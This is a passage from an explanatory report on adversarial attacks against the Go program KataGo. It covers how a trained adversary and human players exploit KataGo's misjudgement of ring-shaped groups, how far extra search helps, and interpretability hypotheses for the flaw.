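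In these traps, KataGo could typically save all or most of the group up to the move before the capture, so a modest amount of search was enough to avoid the loss. The adversary won almost no games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits.

The traps also worked less well against checkpoint 39, a far weaker player. Pelrine attributes this to the many unnecessary defensive moves checkpoint 39 makes when it is ahead. The adversary had left stones in atari all over the board, and capturing one of them often happened to rescue the large group. Human beginners similarly defend at random because they can't tell where a defence is needed. The adversary still won some games, which suggests that checkpoint 39 had not learned to recognize the trap and was often avoiding it by accident.

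From around 270 million training steps, the adversary mostly captured rings, but it struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps. This was probably because many of its captures still came too soon after KataGo's decisive mistake. When KataGo searched with 4,096 visits, successful attacks seemed to need a gap of at least three moves between the mistake and the capture. Towards the end of training, these gaps grew longer and the adversary's win rate against KataGo with search rose sharply.

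The run took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, or 14% of the estimated compute used to train the 2022 network. Much of the run went toward the final gains. The table shows the win rates of three versions of the adversary against the protected network at 4,096 visits.

| GPU-days of training | Share of KataGo's compute | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 64.6% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 95.7% |

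The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of the 56.6 million used to train the 2022 KataGo network. It used a much larger fraction of that network's training compute because KataGo searched up to 131,072 positions per move in the last stages of the adversary's training, and that search counts toward the adversary's total.

Training the adversary took 14 per cent as much compute as training the 2022 network, a small share only because that network had been trained for so long. Wu's original KataGo run took less than a quarter as much compute as the finished adversary. The same compute could therefore have trained a very strong ordinary Go program, so the compute figure doesn't prove that the adversary found a specific flaw. Its poor play against other opponents is better evidence.

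### Whether more search is a remedy

Two moves of lookahead were enough to stop the pass attack. The ring attack also wins less often as KataGo searches more, but that does not prove that search improves KataGo's judgement of rings. Wang and colleagues mention three other possible reasons: the adversary predicts KataGo's moves less accurately, KataGo's play becomes less like the play the adversary trained against, and KataGo might make fewer rings when it searches more. They compare the last to a person who dislikes mushrooms and so is less likely to eat a poisonous one, even if they are bad at telling which ones are poisonous.

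To rule out these explanations, the researchers took positions from finished games and changed only the amount of search. Pelrine chose ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits to the older version of the adversary. In each, he found KataGo's last chance to win, preferring positions where the right and wrong moves were clear. The researchers then checked whether KataGo's search ranked a winning move first.

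| Visits | Positions out of 10 with a winning move ranked first |
|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

In the two positions left at 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a losing move in one and a move that left the outcome undecided in the other. Search clearly helps in these positions. The other three explanations can't account for the improvement, because the ring was already on the board and the adversary made no further moves.

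A second test gave the opposite result. The team took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, again at the last point where it could have won. They gave it a billion visits to choose a move, about a hundred times what programs use in typical computer tournaments, and it chose a losing move in all five.

Both results make sense given how the search works. Researchers had already studied a similar weakness in chess programs. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) describes a search trap as a position where one wrong move gives the opponent a fairly simple winning line, and notes that such traps are common even in grandmaster games. Monte Carlo tree search tends to misjudge them because it averages over many continuations, only a few of which show the danger.

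Suppose a move by KataGo loses the ring by force, but the value head evaluates every position before the capture at 0.99 for KataGo. If one playout in a thousand reaches the capture and returns 0, the move's average is still about 0.989. The move that saves the ring might also score 0.99, so the search barely favors it. Once some playouts have found the capture, the search sends more playouts toward it at the opponent's turns, and the losing move's average eventually falls. How soon this happens depends on how many moves away the capture is and how much probability the policy head gives to each move leading to it.

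If each side has about 100 legal moves at each turn, there are a million possible sequences of three moves, a trillion of six and ten thousand trillion of eight. No feasible search can go through all the longer sequences, so KataGo relies on its network to pick out the few that matter. According to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), searching improves on the raw policy as long as the value estimates are accurate enough. KataGo's estimates are not accurate enough when there is a doomed ring on the board. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) cites a result that, in the worst case, the time a standard form of this search needs to settle on the right move can grow faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree.

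The two tests also used different traps. The first used games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits, so it needed only slightly more search to avoid some of those traps. The second used games that it had lost with a million visits, where it had probably already avoided the easier traps. The second test also used a version of the adversary that had trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits, compared with no more than 256 for the version in the first.

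To check whether the later traps were deeper, Wang and colleagues sampled 25 of the older version's wins at 1,600 visits and 25 of the finished adversary's wins at ten million. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to save the ring until its capture. The average was 6.36 in the first group and 8.36 in the second, a difference that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.014). Six games in the first group had a gap of only three moves, while every game in the second had a gap of at least five. KataGo found the right move in five of those six shallow positions with 500,000 visits. In the sixth, it failed with a million visits but succeeded with 2.5 million.

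By the rough count above, two extra moves multiply the number of possible sequences by ten thousand, so an adversary that sets deeper traps can offset much of what KataGo gains from extra search. The five positions show that a search of a billion visits can fail, but they are too few to estimate how often, and few users could wait for a search that large. Infinite search would play perfectly because it would reach the end of every possible game. Practical amounts of search make the attack harder but don't stop it, even with later networks. Tseng and colleagues trained a ring attacker that won 56% of its games against a May 2024 network using 65,536 visits.

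### A 620-point lead and a beginner's rank

The Elo formula can be run backwards to turn a win rate into a rating difference. The adversary's 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits gives

400 × log₁₀(0.973 ÷ 0.027) ≈ 620 points.

KataGo's estimated rating is about 4,500 at 512 visits and higher at 4,096 visits. Adding 620 to the lower rating puts the adversary above 5,100, while the best human player was rated 3,845. With that gap, the formula predicts that the human would win only about one game in 1,500.

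The adversary loses to beginners. Wang and colleagues let the public play it on the KGS server for a month, and it ranked at around 17 kyu over more than 2,300 games. Kyu grades count down as players improve, from the twenties or higher for beginners to 1 kyu, and the next grade up is 1 dan. A 1-dan amateur is therefore 17 grades above the adversary and should be able to give it the full nine handicap stones and still win comfortably.

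The novice who had beaten the pass adversary also played two games against the cyclic adversary. According to *Human games*, on the project's website, he won by 65.5 points as White and 36.5 as Black. He had beaten the pass adversary by more than 250 points each time, so the cyclic adversary seems to have learned a little more ordinary Go.

As with the pass adversary, the search predicted KataGo's replies rather than a human's. Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would help much, since the cyclic adversary also does badly against some other KataGo networks. Its play against KataGo supports that doubt. An experienced player who commented on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* noticed that the adversary often blunders away a won position several times before making the capture. KataGo rarely punishes these blunders, so training did little to remove them, but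 another opponent might exploit them even without noticing the trap.

The adversary's rating above 5,100 and its rank of 17 kyu each fit the games they were based on, but they can't both describe its general strength. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) explains that when results are not transitive, a player's rating depends on who it plays as well as on how well it plays. The adversary would rate far above every human if only its games against KataGo counted, but it ranked with the beginners on KGS, where it played ordinary humans. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that earlier research had found violations of transitivity among Go programs, though the gap here is unusually large.

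## Attacks by people and attacks on other Go programs

A person can carry out the ring attack without a computer. Pelrine, the 6-dan amateur who annotated the adversary's games, learned it from the game records. According to Wang and colleagues, he then won 14 of 15 games unaided on the KGS server against JBXKata005, a customized version of KataGo that was unconnected with the team and was the strongest bot on the server at the time. Fifteen games is a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for his win rate is roughly 68% to 99.8%, but even the bottom of that range is far above what an amateur could expect from normal play.

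He also beat KataGo itself and Leela Zero, an open-source program that volunteers trained through self-play. Each program searched 100,000 positions per move. Even top professionals normally can't beat either program at that setting.

### How a person sets the trap

The player first places a small group of stones where the program is likely to surround it. The program's stones form a ring as they surround this group. The player rarely has to force this, because surrounding weak enemy stones is usually good play. By move 95 of Pelrine's game against KataGo, KataGo's best move was to complete the ring.

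Next, the player surrounds the ring from the outside. The ring can still escape by capturing the enemy group inside it, which would give it space to make eyes, or part of the outer wall, which would let it break out. So the player has to keep both the inner group and the wall alive longer than the ring.

Then the player closes off the ring's remaining escapes before the program's search finds the danger. The player usually has time to do this because KataGo's estimate of its winning chances drops so late. In one game against JBXKata005, the ring was beyond saving by move 189, but it still had several liberties, and the bot resigned only at move 237.

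Meanwhile, the player also needs enough territory elsewhere for the capture to decide the game. Under area scoring, when a point changes hands, one side loses a point and the other gains one, so capturing a ring of 50 stones changes the margin by 100 points, not counting the inner stones that the capture rescues.

Wang and colleagues annotated four of Pelrine's wins:

| Opponent | Inner group or frame in place | Ring surrounded | Program resigns |
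|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | move 36 | move 122 | move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | move 61 | move 156 | move 199 |
| JBXKata005, no handicap | move 41 | move 133 | move 237 |
| JBXKata005, with nine extra stones | move 38 | move 141 | move 227 |

Pelrine won games in which he gave the bot three and five handicap stones, and in the last game he won after giving it nine. A professional who received nine stones would almost never lose to anyone, human or program. The handicap made the trap harder to set, because the bot's stones surrounded his inner group from the start. His wall was full of defects when he completed it at move 141. The bot could easily have made a living group inside it or captured some key stones, but it did neither in the next 86 moves.

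The Leela Zero game was also closer than the result suggests. At move 95, Pelrine passed up a safe connecting move to try to surround the ring. He succeeded, but at move 156 Leela Zero could still have saved its stones by capturing one of the groups around them.

Earlier ways of beating strong Go programs mostly depended on exact sequences of moves. For example, a player could find a game that a bot had lost and replay the key moves, or steer the bot into a complicated opening that it was known to misplay. Developers can fix an opening once they know about it. Pelrine had learned a general plan that he could adapt to each new board.

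Pelrine also needed much less access than the adversary, which trained on about a million games and ran KataGo's network throughout. He had only a collection of game records. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore develop a method against a program that anyone can download and then use it by hand against a private one.

### Wins by other players

Other people have since beaten KataGo with rings. A player on the Chinese video site Bilibili appears to have repeated Pelrine's nine-stone result against several versions of it. Wang and colleagues also list human wins over ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt (made by the Chinese company Tencent) and Sai. They don't say how many games these players lost, so the list shows that the attack can work on each program but not how reliably. Sai is also a weaker independent test than the others because it is based on Leela Zero.

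Accounts of the attack sometimes mention Golaxy, another strong Chinese program, but the evidence that it is vulnerable is weaker. A Bilibili video shows Golaxy and FineArt misjudging test positions that contain rings. This suggests the same weakness, but an attacker would still have to reach such a position from an empty board. FineArt has since lost real games this way, but Golaxy is not on Wang and colleagues' list.

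KataGo's creator ran a similar check by hand on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's design. All three badly misjudged the rings, which suggests a cause in the design they share with KataGo.

### The adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues also ran the original cyclic adversary, without further training, against the final networks of two of these programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Leela Zero searched up to 40,000 positions per move. ELF OpenGo searched 80,000, as it did when an earlier ELF network beat the professionals. At these settings, each program won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network with 128 visits, which is about the level of search at which KataGo becomes stronger than the best humans.

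The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few wins, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 12% against Leela Zero and from about 1% to 8% against ELF OpenGo. Even the top of each range is far below the 97% win rate against KataGo.

They look different next to the adversary's general strength. The estimates described earlier put ELF OpenGo's final version at 4,395 Elo. Winning 3.5% of games against a player with that rating gives

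4,395 + 400 × log₁₀(0.035 ÷ 0.965) ≈ 3,820,

almost exactly the rating of the best human at the time. Against people, the adversary ranked at only 17 kyu. A real 17-kyu player could play ELF OpenGo for a lifetime and not win once, so five wins are strong evidence of a specific flaw, even though they are too few to pin down the rate. The adversary also got its wins by capturing rings, as it did against KataGo.

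Pelrine used the attack against other programs much more successfully than the adversary did, probably for several reasons. The adversary's search still predicts KataGo's replies, so against Leela Zero it often plans for the wrong reply. Its training also tuned it to how KataGo plays, such as which stones KataGo will surround and which threats it will ignore. Other programs misjudge rings too, but they play differently in ordinary positions, which may make rings harder to set up against them.

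A person who understands the aim of the attack can adapt the plan to the position on the board. Pelrine is also a strong player, unlike the adversary, so he can keep a reasonable share of the board while he sets up the trap.

Nobody has separated these reasons experimentally. The researchers could have put Leela Zero's network into the adversary's search, but this would have taken a lot of engineering, and they weren't sure it would help. KataGo's creator thinks training matters most, and expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would consistently beat the program it was trained against. That seems likely, given how poorly the adversary did even against some of KataGo's own older networks.

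### Shin Jin-seo's match in July 2026

Three years after Wang and colleagues' paper, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by quite different means. He won a best-of-three match in Seoul two games to one, with a two-stone handicap in every game.

PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, from September 2026, overstated Shin's win by calling him the first human to defeat KataGo. Pelrine and others had already beaten it without a handicap. The Korean journalist 천 (2026) was more careful in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, writing after the second game that Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap.

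The Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 gives the fullest account of the first game in *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026). KataGo ran on four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards and had 20 seconds per move. Shin had five hours, then 30 seconds per move, and KataGo could not calculate during his turns. Even so, 20 seconds on that hardware almost certainly allowed far more than the 64 visits at which recent networks become superhuman.

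Shin lost the first game. He tried to avoid fighting and protect his lead, hoping to be about 13 points ahead in the middle of the game, which he thought would be enough to hold on to the end. But he hadn't expected KataGo's third move, and he said afterwards that it had wiped out all his preparation. His lead shrank gradually. At move 90 he made a small mistake that meant he had to kill a white group in the centre, and he couldn't.

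For the second game, Shin chose the "flying dagger", an opening named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting. Two stones are worth about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), and playing a long, known sequence early would leave KataGo less room to win them back. KataGo fought back hard in the middle of the game, and at one point Shin thought he was losing, but he played the endgame accurately and won by 4.5 points.

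Shin probably did not win by exploiting a flaw in how KataGo plays the flying dagger opening. The opening used to be a known weakness of Go programs, but developers had added countermeasures years before, and Shin reportedly chose it to shrink the contested part of the board. Shin then had to survive a difficult fight and win the endgame, which would hardly have been necessary if KataGo had blundered in the opening.

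Shin won the calmer third game by 11.5 points. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), which draws on the Korean news agency Yonhap, describes a contest over territory without a fierce middle-game fight. 서울신문's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승* (2026) credits the win to a strategy of taking territory and avoiding battles.

The evidence suggests that Shin won with orthodox play. The descriptions fit a professional defending a handicap lead, and his two wins were by 4.5 and 11.5 points, whereas the ring attack captures an enormous group and usually wins by 100 points or more, or by resignation. The attack also needs a large, complicated fight, which Shin was mostly trying to avoid. He did depart somewhat from KataGo's style. He trains with AI for more than ten hours a day, and his moves match its suggestions unusually often (37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%). But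 after the match he said that he had played his own Go instead of imitating AI, according to 이데일리's *AI 흉내보다 내 바둑 뒀다"...카타고 2연승 거둔 '인간 최강' 신진서* (2026).

The match therefore gives a rough measure of how far KataGo is ahead in normal play. At the start of the third game, the computer evaluation put Shin 18.5 points ahead with a 99% chance of winning. He had lost the first game with the same handicap and nearly lost the second. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, but a two-stone handicap seems to make a fairly even contest between KataGo and the best human. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, gave a KataGo bot nine stones and won.

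### Ke Jie's advice to play dumb

A month later, Ke Jie told livestream viewers that people could now beat the top Go programs by playing dumb. Ke has won eight world titles and lost 0–3 to AlphaGo in 2017, so his remarks got a lot of attention in China. 网易's *柯洁：人类能赢围棋AI了！靠的不是硬实力是强行扮弱智 装傻欺骗AI* (2026) put the claim in its headline on 19 August, and 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported more of his remarks the next day.

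Ke said people's wins over the programs came from a bug, not from real strength. He explained that researchers had set a very weak AI against a strong one, and that people then found they could do the same by playing messy, foolish-looking moves that the program follows until it is worn down. He said this worked even after giving the program nine stones.

Much of this matches the published work. The weak AI sounds like the adversary, and Pelrine had won a nine-stone handicap game. But "playing dumb" describes the method poorly. Wang and colleagues' simple edge, spiral and random programs did play foolishly, and none did well once KataGo searched even four positions per move. The ring attack looks foolish because the player gives up good moves elsewhere, but it also requires counting liberties carefully and keeping two sets of stones alive, so a beginner who took Ke's advice literally would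 lose.

KataGo learned by playing against itself and had rarely encountered a large ring of stones in danger of capture, whether a human or a program made it. So when 三言财经 suggests that AI can only deal with the normal humans it has seen, this isn't quite right for KataGo.

Ke also said that he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo had he known about the bug in 2017. Nobody can test this, because DeepMind retired AlphaGo after that match and never released it. The claim is plausible, since AlphaGo also combined convolutional networks with tree search, and independent programs with similar designs all misjudge rings. But "certainly" is too strong, because even programs with the weakness differ in how easily they make rings, and Ke would have had only three games to set the trap, against a program he couldn't practise on.

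His claim about today's top programs also needs qualifying somewhat, because KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022. This training makes the trap harder to set, although people have still won games against the retrained networks.

### What "superhuman" should mean

Go players and AI researchers disagree about whether KataGo still counts as superhuman after these wins. One view, which gave the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* its title, is that a program isn't superhuman if people can reliably beat it under the normal rules. Pelrine won nearly every game without cheating or having a computer at the board. If the strongest programs share the weakness, there may be no superhuman Go program.

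One objection is that the credit belongs to a computer, because it found the strategy that Pelrine carried out. KataGo had been public since 2019 and professionals used it every day, yet apparently nobody had exploited its weakness in judging ring-shaped groups until an adversarial program did so after more than 2,000 GPU-days of training.

Pelrine learned from the adversary's games, which counts against saying that humans surpassed KataGo by their own efforts. His wins still stand, because chess and Go players routinely prepare with computers and their wins count even when an engine suggested the opening. A person also can't memorize a tree of millions of positions. Whatever Pelrine took from those games had to be compact enough to remember and general enough to use on boards the adversary had never reached, which is roughly what people mean by understanding a strategy.

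The more important reply is that the two sides are measuring different things. Wang and colleagues distinguish average-case from worst-case performance. If p(o) is the share of games that a program plays against opponent o, and w(o) is its win rate against that opponent, then

average case = Σ p(o) × w(o), and worst case = the smallest w(o).

Suppose a program plays 10,000 people equally often and beats all of them every time except one, who knows the ring attack and wins 14 games in 15. The program's worst-case win rate is under 7%, but its average win rate is above 99.99%, so the weakness would have almost no effect on its Elo rating.

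However, the program's average depends on who its opponents are, and people can teach each other the attack. If 1,000 of the 10,000 learn it, the average drops to about 91%, although the program hasn't changed. Whether KataGo is superhuman on average therefore depends partly on how many of its opponents know about rings. This hardly matters for most uses. A professional who studies openings with KataGo, for example, gets good advice about normal positions. But someone staking money on KataGo against an unknown opponent should care a great deal about the worst case.

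Much of the dispute is about which measure "superhuman" should refer to, since both sides can accept all these facts. The average-case sense fits ordinary usage, and Shin's match supports it because the best human needed two stones to compete. But people often take the word to mean something stronger, that no human could find a way to win, and that is false for the attacked programs.

Wang and colleagues had some reason to expect that a Go program strong on average would also be strong in the worst case. Self-play trains a program against an opponent that is always trying to beat it, so a strong program should already have met and fixed its worst weaknesses. The large gap between average and worst-case performance is therefore more surprising in Go than it would be in a task where training involves no opponent.

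Human champions have never faced the same test, because nobody can make a frozen copy of a professional and play a million games against it. Nobody knows what such a search would find, but it seems unlikely to find a way for a 17-kyu player to win nearly every game. People also learn between games. A professional who lost a large ring to Pelrine would look out for rings in the next game, while a fixed network would still have the same flaw.

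## Why the network misjudges rings of stones

Several programs that different groups trained separately make the same mistake about rings, so the cause is probably not an accident of one training run. There is good evidence that the ring shape itself misleads the network, but how it does so is less clear. The leading hypothesis, from KataGo's creator David Wu, is that the network counts some of a ring's liberties or eyes more than once.

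### Breaking the ring with one stone

The rings in these games have other unusual features, such as a trapped enemy group inside and a wall of enemy stones outside, and any of these might cause KataGo's errors. One player in the forum thread *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo* suspected that KataGo treats the inner stones as dead and doesn't account for their remaining liberties, so it underestimates how long they can hold out against the ring.

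To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues made pairs of boards that differed by only one stone or two adjacent stones. The victim's stones formed a closed ring on one board and a broken ring on the other. In a pair they built by hand, breaking the ring did not change the score, any stone's liberties, which groups were alive, or the best next moves. In a pair from a real game between a person and KataGo, changing the colour of one stone shifted the score by at most one point, too little to affect who was winning. The victim's large group was dead on all four boards. Yet many KataGo networks, playing without search, evaluated the two boards in each pair very differently.

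Wu found the same in his own tests. In many positions, the mistake disappeared when he broke the loop, even if the inner group stayed trapped. It also made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group. These results count against the explanation based on the inner stones, because those stones were just as trapped on the boards that KataGo judged correctly.

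KataGo also misjudges some rings with one stone missing, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the network probably still treats them as rings.

### Confidence in lost games

In the games it loses, KataGo usually puts its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture. Much of that confidence is reasonable, because KataGo has a winning position until its last chance to save the ring, and a strong human in its place would win. The clearest errors come between that last chance and the capture, when the game is already lost but the estimate has not fallen.

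Wang and colleagues scored these estimates with the same kind of penalty used to train the value head, minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result. With natural logarithms, an estimate of 50% gets a penalty of 0.69 whoever wins. An estimate of 99% gets a penalty of only 0.01 if KataGo wins, but 4.6 if it loses. In games that the adversary won, the average penalty was higher than in self-play for most of the game, and came close to the self-play level only about 40 to 50 moves before the end. This fits with KataGo's estimate collapsing just before the capture, since play often continues long afterwards.

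KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move in these games, but the search did not correct the network's error. If the network had merely been uncertain about rings, its estimates would have been closer to 50%, and defending the ring would have looked worthwhile. An extra defensive move appears to gain little when the estimated chance of winning is 99% with or without it.

### Counting the same liberties again

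Wu begins his explanation by noting that information crosses the board slowly in a convolutional network, because each layer passes it only to neighbouring points. He compares this to a game of telephone.

Such a network could naturally count a group's liberties by passing partial counts from stone to stone. In Wu's example, a stone's eastern neighbour passes it a count of three liberties from further east. The stone adds one liberty of its own and passes a count of four to its western neighbour. This works for any group without a large loop, because the count of each liberty can reach a given stone by only one route. In a ring, the counts can keep going round, with no record of which liberties they already include.

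This toy example illustrates the hypothesis, but nobody has found such a circuit in KataGo. A row of 16 stones, numbered 1 to 16, has one liberty next to stone 1 and another next to stone 9. In each round, every stone sends each neighbour the sum of its own liberties and the latest number it received from its other neighbour. A stone's estimate of the group's liberties is its own liberties plus the latest numbers from both sides.

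Now join stone 16 to stone 1 to make a ring, and compare the estimates at stone 5, which touches neither liberty.

| Rounds | Estimate in the line | Estimate in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 6 |
| 28 | 2 | 8 |
| 32 | 2 | 8 |

After four rounds, stone 5 has received a count of one liberty from each side, and its estimate is correct in both the line and the ring. In the line, the estimate stays correct because the counts stop at the ends. In the ring, the count for each liberty also reaches stone 5 the long way round by round 12, which doubles the estimate. The counts then begin another circuit. In general, if a ring has n stones and L liberties, a stone touching none of those liberties counts 2kL liberties after kn rounds.

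KataGo's 2022 network is deep enough for information to travel round a ring of stones more than once. It has 40 blocks, each with two layers that can move information one point in any direction, so information could in principle travel about 80 points. That is five times round a ring of 16 stones, or twice round a ring of 40. The network's pooling layers also carry information across the whole board at once, but only as averages and maximums, which don't show which liberties belong to which group.

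To count a ring's liberties correctly, the network would have to track where each liberty came from or which parts of the ring it had already counted. Wu expects this to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity. The network handles small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, because a few layers can span the whole shape and training includes huge numbers of examples.

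Wu said he was more than 70% confident that this account is broadly right. He was more cautious in a later interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, saying that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake.

### Liberties or eyes

The simplest version of the hypothesis doesn't account for KataGo's input, which already marks every stone whose group has exactly one, two or three liberties. KataGo therefore doesn't need to work out small liberty counts, and in the toy example it would have the right answer from the start.

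In six of the 25 sampled losses at 1,600 visits, the capture came three moves after KataGo's last chance to save the ring. The adversary made only two of those three moves, so the ring probably had about two liberties left, and the network's input would have marked them. Miscounting liberties is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Counting eyes twice might explain these cases better. A group with two eyes is safe even if they are its only two liberties, so the marked liberties are consistent with the network mistakenly judging the group alive. Wu suggested this possibility himself, posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*. He described a method that follows a group in every direction, adding up eyes, liberties or both until it reaches the ends, which a large ring does not have.

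He made the case for eyes in more detail in comments on Du's *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model* (2023), a study of Leela Zero. If a network carries one eye around the loop and counts it again, it counts two, and in the training data groups with two or more eyes almost always live, whatever surrounds them. An inflated liberty count has a less definite effect, because a group with many liberties but no eyes will still die if all the enemy groups around it are alive.

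Wu also doubts that networks count literal liberties. He expects them to track something closer to what strong players call fighting liberties, the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture a group. A group may have two empty points next to it but take three moves to capture, because the opponent has to connect some stones before safely playing on one of those points. The number can also depend on a ko or on which enemy group is trying to make the capture. Such a count would be hard to find in a network's activations, so Wu advised researchers to look at eyes first.

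A common rule about eyes also fails for rings. An eye is usually false, meaning it won't help keep the group alive, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The opponent can then cut off and capture some of the stones around it. In a ring, those stones may still connect the long way round, so two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. Go players call this shape a two-headed dragon. Wu told Go Magic that it confuses people too, but that they usually understand it quickly once someone explains it.

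This rule would make a network underrate a ring, whereas double counting would make it overrate one. The forum thread includes a possible example of underrating, in which KataGo started a complicated ko fight or played elsewhere instead of simply killing a large group belonging to the adversary. Another contributor argued that mistakes in both directions are normal when a network hasn't learned a concept. That seems right, and it suggests that the problem is a general failure to judge rings and that double counting may be only part of it.

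### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues also looked for the mistake in KataGo's activations, the numbers that each layer computes and passes on. Each layer they examined in the 2022 network has 256 channels, each with one number for every point on the board. They compared the activations on boards with and without a ring. They also compared nine versions of KataGo on the same boards: the 2022 network, four earlier ones and four later ones. The two newest had trained on positions with rings.

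Those two networks differed from the 2022 network much more than the others did, so training on rings had changed them more than a similar amount of ordinary training did. The early layers hardly differed, but the gap became pronounced around layer 16 and grew especially at layers 21 and 22.

At layer 26, training on rings changed the values of two or three channels across the entire board. Wang and colleagues found a similar effect on the same channels when they kept the 2022 network and broke the ring instead.

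Two further comparisons helped test this. In one pair of boards, the ring was alive, so KataGo correctly rated it as safe. Breaking the ring still changed the channels, but less strongly. In the other pair, the ring was already broken on both boards, and the researchers changed an irrelevant stone. The channels showed nothing unusual, so they were not reacting to just any small change.

This does not establish that the channels cause the mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the channels might only record the result of a misjudgement made earlier in the network, since the activations had begun to diverge several layers before. The channels could even represent something as general as who is winning. Breaking a dead ring and training on rings both change KataGo's estimate of who is winning, so either would alter such a channel. The change would be smaller when the ring is alive, and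 absent when an irrelevant stone changes. The direction of the difference also depended on whose turn it was, as it would for a channel that represents the current player's chances.

By layer 26, information could have travelled about 50 points, enough to go once round a ring of 50 stones. The location is therefore compatible with Wu's hypothesis, but also with many other explanations in which the network needs many layers to combine information from distant parts of the board.

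### A stronger test, on ladders

A more convincing experiment would change the suspect channels and see whether KataGo's evaluation changed with them. Du did this with Leela Zero for a different tactic, the ladder.

In a ladder, one player chases a few stones diagonally across the board. At each step the defender has only one move that might escape, and the attacker has only one that continues the chase. The attacker captures the stones if they reach the edge, but if they first reach a friendly stone, known as a ladder breaker, they escape and usually leave the attacker's position badly weakened. The attacker therefore has to notice a single stone that may be on the far side of the board.

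Du made 50 pairs of boards, each with the same ladder but with a breaker on only one of them. Leela Zero's policy head typically gave the move that continues the ladder a probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one. Du then ran the network on the boards without a breaker, but replaced some of the activations with those from the matching boards that had one. The effect of a replacement was

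(log P after replacement − log P without breaker) ÷ (log P with breaker − log P without breaker),

where P is the probability of the move that continues the ladder. A result of 0 means that the replacement did nothing, and a result of 1 means that the network behaved as if the breaker were there.

Replacing channel 118 alone in the first five layers gave a result of 0.799, equivalent to lowering the typical probability from 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel gave only 0.157. The network's decision therefore depended heavily on 1,805 numbers, one for each of the 361 points in each of the five layers.

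Even this did not fully explain how Leela Zero reads ladders. Channel 118 behaved almost identically when Du moved a stone so that there was no ladder on the board, so it doesn't detect ladders as such. Du also studied only one of the four directions a ladder can run in, although two other researchers found similar channels for the other three.

For the corresponding test on rings, researchers could run KataGo on a board with a ring, but replace the channels at layer 26 with those from the matching board without one. If KataGo then judged the group correctly, the mistake would at least pass through those channels. Researchers could repeat the replacement at earlier layers to find where the mistake starts. Wang and colleagues suggested studying these channels further and perhaps intervening on them, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

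Recent research on game-playing networks has mostly studied other questions. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) finds patterns that help explain Go positions, but it uses KataGo to evaluate them and doesn't explain KataGo's errors. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) is closer in method, extracting interpretable features from the chess program Leela Chess Zero and altering them to trace how the network reaches a decision. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) finds that a chess network's learned expectations can override its look-ahead.

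Such tools might be useful for studying rings, but finding a concept inside a network would not show that the network uses it properly when it acts. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which tests language models on Go, makes this point about concepts that can be read from a model's activations. KataGo might, for example, have a channel that detects rings and still fail to use it when judging whether a group is alive.

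### Earlier blind spots

Go programs had well-known weaknesses before anyone attacked them with rings of stones. Ladders are among the first tactics beginners learn, yet *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo often mishandled them. According to Wang and colleagues, many programs had this problem, and it could persist with thousands of playouts per move. A ladder has almost no branches, but it can last for dozens of moves, and its outcome can depend on a stone in the opposite corner.

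KataGo avoids the problem because its developer, Wu, wrote a separate program to read ladders. Wu feeds the results into the network, marking stones that a ladder could capture and moves that would start one. This is also why Du studied Leela Zero, which must learn to read ladders without such help.

Programs also sometimes failed to notice that they could capture a large group, or were about to lose one, in positions that an intermediate human would judge correctly. Wu mentions cases in which Leela Zero could not tell that a large group was in atari. He takes this as a sign that networks rely on many rules of thumb that usually work, rather than learning a general method of counting liberties. KataGo's liberty inputs were meant to help, but they did not prevent the mistakes about rings.

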